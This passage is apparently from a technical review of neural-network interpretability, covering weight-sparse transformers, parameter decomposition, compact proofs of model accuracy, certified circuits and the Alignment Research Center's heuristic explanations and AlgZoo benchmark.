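| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights are evidently unnecessary on typical text, but the remaining 50 million are still 17 times as many as the original parameters. Cutting the total to about the original number of parameters damaged the model significantly. Nearly half of a random sample of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, so Turner and colleagues doubt that a better score would help much. They think the model needs to be described in terms of different features.

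Both scores are averages, so they can miss rare mechanisms. In the two-route network, with c = 1 on one input in 10,000, removing the b-neuron's connection to the output changes the result on one input in 20,000. Removing the a-neuron's connection changes it on almost half. The second route therefore has an average effect about 10,000 times smaller and would be removed first. Scoring each weight by its largest effect on any possible input would keep the route, but it would also bring back interference weights that matter only on strange inputs.

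### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

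They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks with every other node fixed at its mean activation. At the same overall loss, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models. The circuit for closing a string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

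The main components of that circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. Someone checking for a second mechanism could feasibly examine the other 32. The key components for a harder task, closing nested lists, have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues thought it would be difficult to trace that circuit without examples of the task.

The list circuit provided the best evidence that knowing a mechanism can reveal unseen failures. The model detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues inferred that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average and that a very long list would dilute it. Both kinds of input made the full model close lists incorrectly. The second also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the failure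 was not limited to sparse models.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), a summary of the work by its lead author, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The weights are the same on every input, but the search that selects a circuit still depends on examples. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the smaller circuits on two of three tasks and showed that the search can find mechanisms the model does not use.

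One of Drori's tasks was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", matching the gender of the first name. In every sentence used for the search, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the 77 circuits almost always chose the wrong word. The search could also find a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and suspects that using zero ablation made the problem worse.

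In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time, found where in a body of text this changed the model's predictions, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text and applied to no more than half of all positions. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's reliably got a passing rule, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no such explanation.

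Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. At a given size, making a model sparser makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described both the compute requirement and the limit on size as unsolved. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to mirror existing ordinary ones, and could change an ordinary model's choice of quotation mark by editing its sparse counterpart, but they consider these results preliminary.

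### Decomposing the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and rewrites its weights as a sum of simple parts. A part might read one direction in the activations and write another, which in matrix notation is

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each v is the direction a part reads and each u is the direction it writes. The first such method, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), assumed that a network's mechanisms add up in this way. That held approximately in the networks it covered, but whether it holds in large ones is an open question. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the aim that the parts should add up to the original weights and that as few as possible should be needed on any input.

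A set of parts can meet these two requirements and still explain nothing. For example, it could be a lookup table, with a separate part for every training input, each designed to produce the right output on that input alone, plus one more part that makes the total equal the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) excludes this with a stricter condition that the parts an input doesn't need must be removable in any combination without changing the output. The lookup table fails because leaving in a part made for another input would change the output.

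The same condition lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one input needs the parts in S₁ and another needs those in S₂, a network containing both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. In principle, they could keep adding inputs until they had described the whole network.

Testing every combination of removals is impossible, so during training an adversary searches for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They obtained about 10,000 parts that were in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts included, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the needed parts raised the loss to as much as 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% of its training.

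The decomposition did not withstand an adversarial search for harmful ways to remove supposedly unnecessary parts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so these removals can change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, since an adversary can exploit harmless noise, but they don't know how much resistance is enough to combine explanations safely.

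In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues introduced a more efficient method in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way, with some further training, and a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. When they replaced only one matrix, the method was as accurate as transcoders while using less than 1% of the data.

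Yan and colleagues normally fit the two matrices to a sample of activations, which makes the approximation most accurate in the directions that are common in the sample. The approximation could therefore be poor in the direction of a rare mechanism. They also offer a version that uses only the weights and treats all directions equally, which is preferable in principle for claims about every input. However, this version can be less accurate on ordinary text, because some of its limited accuracy goes to directions the model seldom uses.

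### Why large models are still unreadable

The two-route network has seven nonzero numbers, while the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues worry that large models will eventually need billions of features. Automated tools could handle some of the analysis, but scale is only part of the difficulty.

The features are also inexact. *Sparse Transformer* describes a language model built so that its true units are known, so what a transcoder recovers can be checked against them. The cosine similarity between the true output vectors and the closest ones in the transcoder averaged 0.709, where 1 is a perfect match. At that similarity, only about half of a vector's squared length lies along the true direction, and the rest can create false virtual weights or hide real ones.

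A virtual weight describes how one feature affects another through the running state at the same position in the text. Effects between positions also depend on each head's attention pattern, which changes with the prompt. A complete account from the weights would also have to explain how that pattern depends on pairs of features.

In the two-route network, a zero weight was enough to rule out a path. In a large model, interference gives almost every pair of features some connection, so few paths can be ruled out this way. A researcher who found a small virtual weight from "make of scanner" to "malignant" would have to determine whether it could ever change a diagnosis. That depends on how active the scanner feature can become and which other features can be active at the same time. We know b and c can both be 1 because we defined the inputs, but nobody has a list of the combinations of features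 that can occur in a language model.

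## Proving the explanation for every input

The two-route network, y = ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(b + c − 1), ignores b on every input with c = 0, because b − 1 is never positive and the ReLU turns it into 0. This argument is already a proof, and it would still hold if b could be any number between 0 and 1, where testing could not cover every value. A trained network's weights are never this tidy, so a proof about one also has to show that the untidy parts cannot change the result.

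### Compact proofs for finding the largest number

A compact proof establishes a bound on a network's performance and is much shorter than checking every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. The team trained 151 of them from different random starts, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

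The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists and count the right answers. This brute-force proof is exact and requires no understanding of the network, but it becomes impractical as the lists get longer. For lists of 20 numbers, it would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3.

A shorter proof has to use the mechanism. The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model usually outputs the largest one. The order of the list has almost no influence, and neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

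The proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem is that, for every network with this architecture, the calculation never gives a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. Researchers then carry out the calculation on one network's weights. The record of that calculation is far longer than the theorem, so they measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

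The calculation saves work by grouping inputs and assuming the worst within each group. Take the list 40, 62, 3, 0. The network should answer 62, but it could fail if the other numbers draw away too much attention or push the output towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues proved that the worst mixture of other numbers is always an extreme one, in which at most one number appears besides the largest and the last. So if the network is right on simpler lists of this kind, such as 40, 62, 40, 0 and 3, 62, 3, 0, it must also be right on the original list.

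They also assumed the worst-case order. The largest number, the last number, the third number and how often the third number appears then determine each case, which allows at most 64 × 64 × 64 × 4 = 1,048,576 cases. The proof is called "cubic" because of the 64³ factor.

A "sub-cubic" proof never considers three numbers at once. Because the head gives little attention to numbers far below the largest, the proof can treat them together and assume the worst one. If another number in the list is too close to the largest, the proof counts the network as wrong on that list. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier talk on the project, Gross put the number of cases at about 65,000.

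| Proof | Estimated operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the correction described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores and direct path also simplified | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The last proof takes no less compute than the other sub-cubic proofs at this network size, but the compute needed for parts of it would grow more slowly as the network got larger.

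Much of the loss comes from taking the worst case of two quantities separately when both depend on the same thing. Suppose one contribution to the output is k and another is −k, where k varies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their lowest values, 0 and −10, gives a worst case of −10. Gross and colleagues avoided part of this loss by moving the shared quantity into one of the two terms before taking the worst case, which doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

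This proof guarantees that the network is right on 70.2% of inputs. The network is also right on nearly all of the other 29.8%, but the proof cannot establish that. The shorter proofs are useful because they remain feasible when brute force does not. For lists of 20 numbers, the cubic method guaranteed 88.4% accuracy in under two minutes.

These proofs also avoid a weakness of random testing, whose results apply only to the source of the test inputs. Each proof certifies that the network is right on every list in particular groups, however rare the list. If a new source supplied only lists from those groups, the guaranteed accuracy would be 100%. One technical gap remains because the proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although computers round the results.

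A compact proof resembles an ablation that replaces everything the explanation leaves out with the most damaging values possible. The better the explanation fits the network, the less damage these values can do. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks whose attention scores fitted the simple explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value the method because it measures both an explanation's accuracy, through the bound, and its simplicity, through the proof's length.

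### Structureless errors

The attention scores in these transformers come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very simple because its main component, which corresponds to the size of the number, is about 620 times as large as the next one. Researchers can shorten the proof further by splitting each matrix into a simple part and a small remainder, which avoids multiplying the matrices in full. Gross and colleagues call the resulting errors structureless because the remainders have no visible pattern.

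In one network, Gross found that the four remainders multiplied together could change the difference between two attention scores by at most about 1.85. A proof that uses little compute cannot rely on this figure, because finding it requires the full multiplication. It has to assume the worst case, in which each remainder stretches its input as much as it can and the result points in the direction that the next remainder stretches most. The largest stretches were about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30 and give a bound of about 43 on the difference. A method that used even less compute gave a bound of 2,732.

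The real remainders do not line up like this, but proving that is hard without doing the multiplication that the proof was meant to avoid. The final guarantee can therefore be very weak. When Gross and colleagues used a simple method of this kind on the direct path, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

Deeper networks make the problem worse, since each layer can magnify the errors of the one before. If a layer can stretch a difference by at most a factor K and adds an error of its own of at most δ, then

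error after this layer ≤ K · (error before it) + δ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01, the bound after 20 layers is about 10,500, even if the real error never exceeds 0.1.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this inequality to generate compact proofs automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers. The resulting bounds were informative for a single MLP layer of a language model with 33 million parameters, but vacuous (they guaranteed nothing) for the whole model.

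Part of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered. In ordinary crosscoders, that feature supplied on average only 30% of the neuron's total input from features. An extra training penalty raised its share to 60% and barely worsened reconstruction, so some of the error is avoidable.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, understanding the features better will not be enough to produce tight worst-case bounds. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, considers proof too strict a standard.

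### The dispute over group operations

Compact proofs have already helped to judge between rival explanations of how a network combines two elements of a mathematical group. For example, the elements might be two ways of shuffling five cards, and the network has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, so the network has 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

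Chughtai and others proposed in 2023 that such networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and others later proposed, for the same task, a mechanism based on cosets, which are families of shuffles such as all those that move the first card to third place. On their account, each neuron detects when the answer lies outside a particular coset and raises the logits of the answers outside it.

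In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. If each of four cards has its own corner of a regular tetrahedron, every shuffle corresponds to a way of moving the tetrahedron onto itself. They found such a tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on four cards. For five cards, the corresponding structure is five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and each neuron in the circuit uses a pair of them.

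To compare the explanations, they wrote programs called verifiers, which work as follows:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, find a lower bound on the idealised network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer's logit over all others.
3. Find an upper bound on how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
4. Count the input as correct if the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

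For example, if the right answer leads by at least 5 in the idealised network, and the real network's deviations can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. The explanation implies that the idealised network treats all pairs of shuffles alike, so one run is enough to check the margins for all of them.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
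| Based on cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Based on the new explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

These are averages over 100 networks trained on five cards. The new explanation gave a bound near 100% for about half of them, including 45 with a bound of at least 95%, and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues then inspected the failures and found that many of these networks deviated from the explanation, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. For the 55 networks without a known deviation, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks gave essentially perfect answers, so testing their outputs would not have shown which ones the explanation fitted.

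Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly. All the networks had both the matrix pattern and the coset pattern, and any set of weights with both patterns must have the geometric structure that Wu and colleagues found. But neither earlier account described precisely how the neurons combine. Chughtai and others had treated the ReLU step as a black box, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, including some that would not work.

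Two kinds of four-dimensional matrix can represent these shuffles, and networks learn one of them much more often. The new explanation also accounts for this difference. Wu and colleagues worked out that the common kind needs at least 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair from five points, while the rare kind has ten points and needs 100.

A high bound is stronger evidence for an explanation than a low bound is against one. A sound verifier never reports a bound above the network's true accuracy, even when the explanation it receives is false. But a bound of 0% may only mean that a partly correct explanation was translated into a proof too pessimistically, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge about their coset verifier. Interventions, by contrast, could appear to support a false explanation here. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments by Stander and others on a network where the coset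 explanation could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

### Circuits certified over regions of images

Compact proofs bound accuracy. Another approach is to prove that a circuit agrees with its network over a continuous region of inputs, such as every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require that

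‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of a chosen image

Here δ is the tolerance, and the components outside the circuit have fixed values, such as zero. To check the condition, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. They then use a neural network verifier, a program that bounds a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs, to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

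They tested this on small image classifiers. The table compares circuits found by checking sampled images with circuits certified at every step of the search.

| Images | Sampled circuits that met the condition | Certified circuits that did | Time per sampled circuit | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
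| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most of the ordinary circuits failed on some input very close to images on which they had passed. The certified circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, for example, they had 19.2 components instead of 16.5.

A further guarantee covers ablation with any values that the components outside the circuit could take on a region of other inputs, while the image stays fixed. The result therefore does not depend on choosing a particular replacement value, such as zero or the mean. Circuits found with mean ablation met this condition in 33% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 63% on TaxiNet. Certifying a CIFAR-10 circuit this way took about 90 minutes.

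Hadad and colleagues also studied what it means for a circuit to have no unnecessary components. Suppose a circuit has three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, so each looks essential, but removing both leaves the output unchanged. They proved that their step-by-step search leaves no such removable group when three conditions hold: the circuit has both guarantees, the region for ablation includes the region for inputs, and any mixture of the possible activations is itself possible.

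The guarantees cover small regions around a batch of chosen images, and a different photograph of the same object usually lies far outside them. A circuit that is complete within a region can fail outside it. In the version of the two-route network that uses ReLU(2c − 1) in place of c, the output is exactly a as long as a and b are between 0 and 1 and c is between 0 and 0.5. A verifier would correctly certify the a-neuron as a complete circuit for that region, but at c = 1 the output is b.

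### Circuits certified against changes to the dataset

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) instead proves that the circuit would have been the same if the researchers had used slightly different examples to find it. The method works with any procedure for finding circuits. It deletes a random selection of the examples, finds a circuit from those that remain, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as part of the final circuit if the component appears in nearly all of these circuits, and as outside it if the component appears in almost none. The method leaves the rest undecided and omits them from the final circuit.

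The guarantee is that no certified decision changes if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example, and τ is the share of circuits that must agree. For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues normally used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, for which the formula gives 1.17, so r = 1. With these settings, the guarantee covers a change to one example. Their largest r was 59, which requires deleting about 99% of the examples each time and therefore a large dataset. Because the method estimates the shares from 1,000 random samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

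The method is fast enough for much larger networks than those of Hadad and colleagues. It took about 2.4 times as long as finding a circuit once. Anani and colleagues applied it to the image classifiers ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and to GPT-2 Small. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit had 58% fewer connections than an ordinary one and was equally accurate.

But a stable circuit can still be wrong. If all the examples have c = 0, the method would certify that the two-route network's b-neuron is outside the circuit, and adding one example with c = 1 would not change the decision.

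The results on images are also a reason for caution. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are difficult for image classifiers, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues regard this as a sign that the circuits capture the right concept. But circuits that succeed where the network fails are doing something different from the network, which is a problem if they are meant to explain it. The score is also easy to inflate because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get 100% on crocodiles.

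### Correct outputs and the reasons for them

Proving that a network's outputs are correct does not prove that the named features are the reason. Checking every input by brute force, for example, gives the best possible bound on accuracy but explains nothing. A compact proof supports the explanation behind it, because a short proof with a tight bound would be hard to find if the explanation were badly wrong. But this is an inference from the proof's existence, and the theorem itself is only about accuracy. For example, one could prove that the two-route network outputs a on 99.995% of inputs, even though the network uses b whenever c = 1.

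To prove a claim about reasons, researchers have to put the reasons into the theorem. If f is the network's output, the claim "b never affects the output" is

f(a, b, c) = f(a, b′, c) for all allowed values of a, b, b′ and c

For the two-route network, a verifier would reject this claim and return a counterexample. With a = 0 and c = 1, changing b from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. The claim is true when restricted to c = 0, as the one-line proof at the start of this section shows. For a medical network that should ignore the make of the scanner, a proof that the make does not affect the output would be more useful than a bound on accuracy.

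Such a theorem can exclude a wrong feature, but it does not show how the network uses the right one. The alternative network that cancels a instead of blocking it has the same outputs, so any theorem about outputs holds for both. Distinguishing them requires a theorem about internal values, such as "the a-neuron equals 0 whenever c = 1", or about the effect of replacing those values. The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues have this form. The ablation guarantee of Hadad and colleagues proves that a set of components is enough to give nearly the same output, but it does not identify what those components compute.

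### Obstacles to proofs about large models

#### Difficulty and scale

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so 100 of them allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Answering exact questions about ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every such problem, though particular networks may be much easier than the hardest cases. Hadad and colleagues ran into another NP-complete problem when finding the smallest circuit, but modern solvers can often handle it in practice.

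Verifiers usually save time by tracking a range of possible values for each neuron instead of every combination of values. Each range includes every value the neuron can take, but it can be far too wide. If x is between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the range of each term computes a range of −1 to 1. This loss of precision builds up over many layers in the same way as structureless errors.

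In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verifiers to the sparse autoencoders and transcoders of language models, mainly GPT-2, to bound the error of these substitutes when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. The bounds were fairly small in early layers but grew in later ones. The largest errors the researchers could find also grew, so loose bounds alone don't explain the growth.

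Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind lowered the bound on its error by about 90%. Even so, the researchers could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 after such replacements. The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word.

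These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. The verifier could not follow a set of sentences through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff built the region for each layer from the activations of sampled sentences. To join the layers into one proof, they would have to show that every output from one layer's region falls inside the next layer's region. For the layer-6 autoencoder, the regions were still about five times too small.

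#### AI tools for writing proofs

Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This makes the mathematical part of a proof easier to write and more reliable. AI could also help find explanations and turn them into verifiers, which people have mostly done by hand for each network and task. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a sound verifier gives a valid bound even if the explanation is wrong. Gross presents this as a main motivation for compact proofs.

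AI tools could shorten the calculation on the network's weights only by finding a better argument for why the errors stay small. If the errors have no structure, there may be no short argument.

#### Defining "right" for language

Finding the largest number has an exact definition, so a proof can refer to the right answer. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful request, a truthful answer or a good reason for a diagnosis. Researchers can use a substitute that a computer can check, but the proof is then about the substitute. Ladner and Althoff, for example, treated sentences as having the same meaning if they differed only by synonyms from a dictionary. Replacing a word with a synonym often changes the meaning slightly, so if GPT-2's prediction changes too, the new prediction may be a mistake or may be reasonable.

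The names of features raise the same difficulty. A proof could show that one neuron decides every diagnosis and that no other path through the network affects the result. To prove that the neuron responds to tumours, someone would first have to define, in terms of pixels, which images show a tumour. Without that definition, the proof covers only the neuron's role in the network, and the label "tumour" still depends on tests with sample images.

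## Estimating behaviour from the mechanism without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, tries to estimate what a network does from its structure without proving anything. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it may be possible for networks far too large for a useful proof.

### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable because of structureless errors, like those that weakened the compact proofs. Such errors are often harmless only because they follow no pattern, and it is very hard to prove that no pattern exists. For example, mathematicians have long believed that a tenth of π's decimal digits are zeros, but they still considered a proof out of reach when ARC wrote the paper.

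A heuristic explanation assumes there is no pattern except where someone has pointed one out. For π, this immediately gives the estimate that each digit appears a tenth of the time. If someone later finds a pattern in the digits, the estimate has to change, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever people discover.

Interpretability researchers already estimate behaviour from mechanisms without a proof. For example, the weights between an early curve detector and a later one suggest that the first excites the second. This holds only if no other neuron cancels the first detector's signal. A proof would have to show that no such neuron exists, but researchers assume this until somebody finds one.

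A mechanistic estimate is a number deduced this way from a network's structure. In the two-route network, the b-neuron is active only when b and c are both 1. If b is 1 half the time, c is 1 on one input in 10,000 and the two are independent, the neuron is active on

1/2 × 1/10,000 = 1/20,000

of inputs. We can work this out without running the network, but the estimate depends on the assumption of independence. If b is always 1 when c = 1, the true rate is twice as high, and if b is always 0 then, the neuron is never active.

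ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the transformers that output the largest of four numbers. It roughly follows the reasoning of the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were.

### Surprise accounting

An accurate estimate does not necessarily come from a good explanation, since a lookup table can be accurate too. ARC compares explanations by adding up two kinds of surprise:

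total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the things about the network that had to turn out a certain way for the explanation to work. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. Both are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit.

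ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its two halves take the same eight true-or-false inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits it costs | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
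| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin flip. Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes one bit of explanation. Because an OR gate outputs TRUE on three of its four possible inputs, this lowers the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

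The pattern of NOT gates involves 15 pairs of matching connections and takes 15 more bits to describe. In the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate, and in the other seven, both do or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the inputs and weakens by half at each layer, reaching −0.125 at the final gate. This negative correlation raises the chance of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125, which saves barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern.

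The last pattern takes only seven bits, one for each pair of gates, and completes the explanation. One half is the exact negation of the other, so one of them is always TRUE. The pattern of NOT gates was almost useless on its own, but the explanation needs both patterns.

ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into the network. Here, someone chose one half of the network at random and built the other half to match. That fixed 23 yes-or-no choices, so there is no reason to look for a better explanation. The complete explanation is a proof in this case, but it need not be in others.

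Under this kind of accounting, a rule for rare exceptions lowers the total only after many inputs. Suppose we explain the two-route network as "the output is a, except on one input in 20,000". The exceptions leave about 0.0008 bits of surprise per input, or 8 bits over 10,000 inputs. If adding the rule about c takes 10 bits, the total is lower without it until we count about 13,000 inputs.

### AlgZoo

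In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks, as a test for people trying to understand neural networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on four kinds of simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and update a few hidden neurons after each.

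| Numbers in the list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Everything |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less everything |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | The role of five hidden neurons |

In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. If the numbers are x₀ and x₁, the smallest network chooses between them by the sign of

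a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, their values guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they would have to be equal, but they match only to about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong when x₀ and x₁ are very close. From this, ARC deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured one. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

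The total surprise of this explanation is about 40 bits. Checking the signs and sizes of the parameters accounts for 14, and comparing a₀ with a₁ in four regions accounts for another 4. The near-equality in the other two regions accounts for the remaining 22. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection that training applied.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical because their number grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC saved work by using approximate symmetries between regions, and its estimate was about as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC also understood both networks well enough to build better ones by hand, with accuracies of 100% and 99.99%.

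The 432-parameter network was much harder. One hidden neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised the maximum. ARC worked out similar formulas for three more neurons, two of which involve the maximum with one earlier number left out. These maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. ARC used all ten of these maximums to build a network by hand that was right 99% of the time.

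But the handmade network has 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has 16, and ARC could not match most of the neurons in one to neurons in the other. The formulas for the first five neurons in the trained network are only approximate, and the other 11 are mostly more densely connected. ARC could not turn what it knew into a good estimate of the 95.3% accuracy, even though five clearly labelled neurons and a working copy of the algorithm would pass for an explanation in many papers.

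ARC challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. It wrote that success on most of the larger AlgZoo models would be a major research breakthrough. ARC's main published advance since then concerns networks with random weights, which are easier in one respect because they have no learned structure to explain.

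### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is hard to beat because it works on any network and requires no understanding. If someone averages a network's output over N random inputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well. For every network, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, with which an estimator can achieve

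average squared error ≤ average variance / N

in roughly the time it takes to run the network N times. The averages are over many questions about the same network. With only one question, the "explanation" could just state the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example of how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose the known structure of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those hundred outputs but still assume an average of 0 on the remaining inputs, because the known structure gives no reason to expect the same output there. This seems too cautious when the inputs are random, but the same caution avoids the mistake of assuming that the two-route network must use a when c = 1 because it does when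 c = 0.

ARC argues for the principle by giving two reasons a network's average output can differ from a simple estimate. The difference may have structure behind it, which the explanation can describe. Otherwise, it comes from many effectively random cases, and the estimator can use its time to check as many of them as sampling would.

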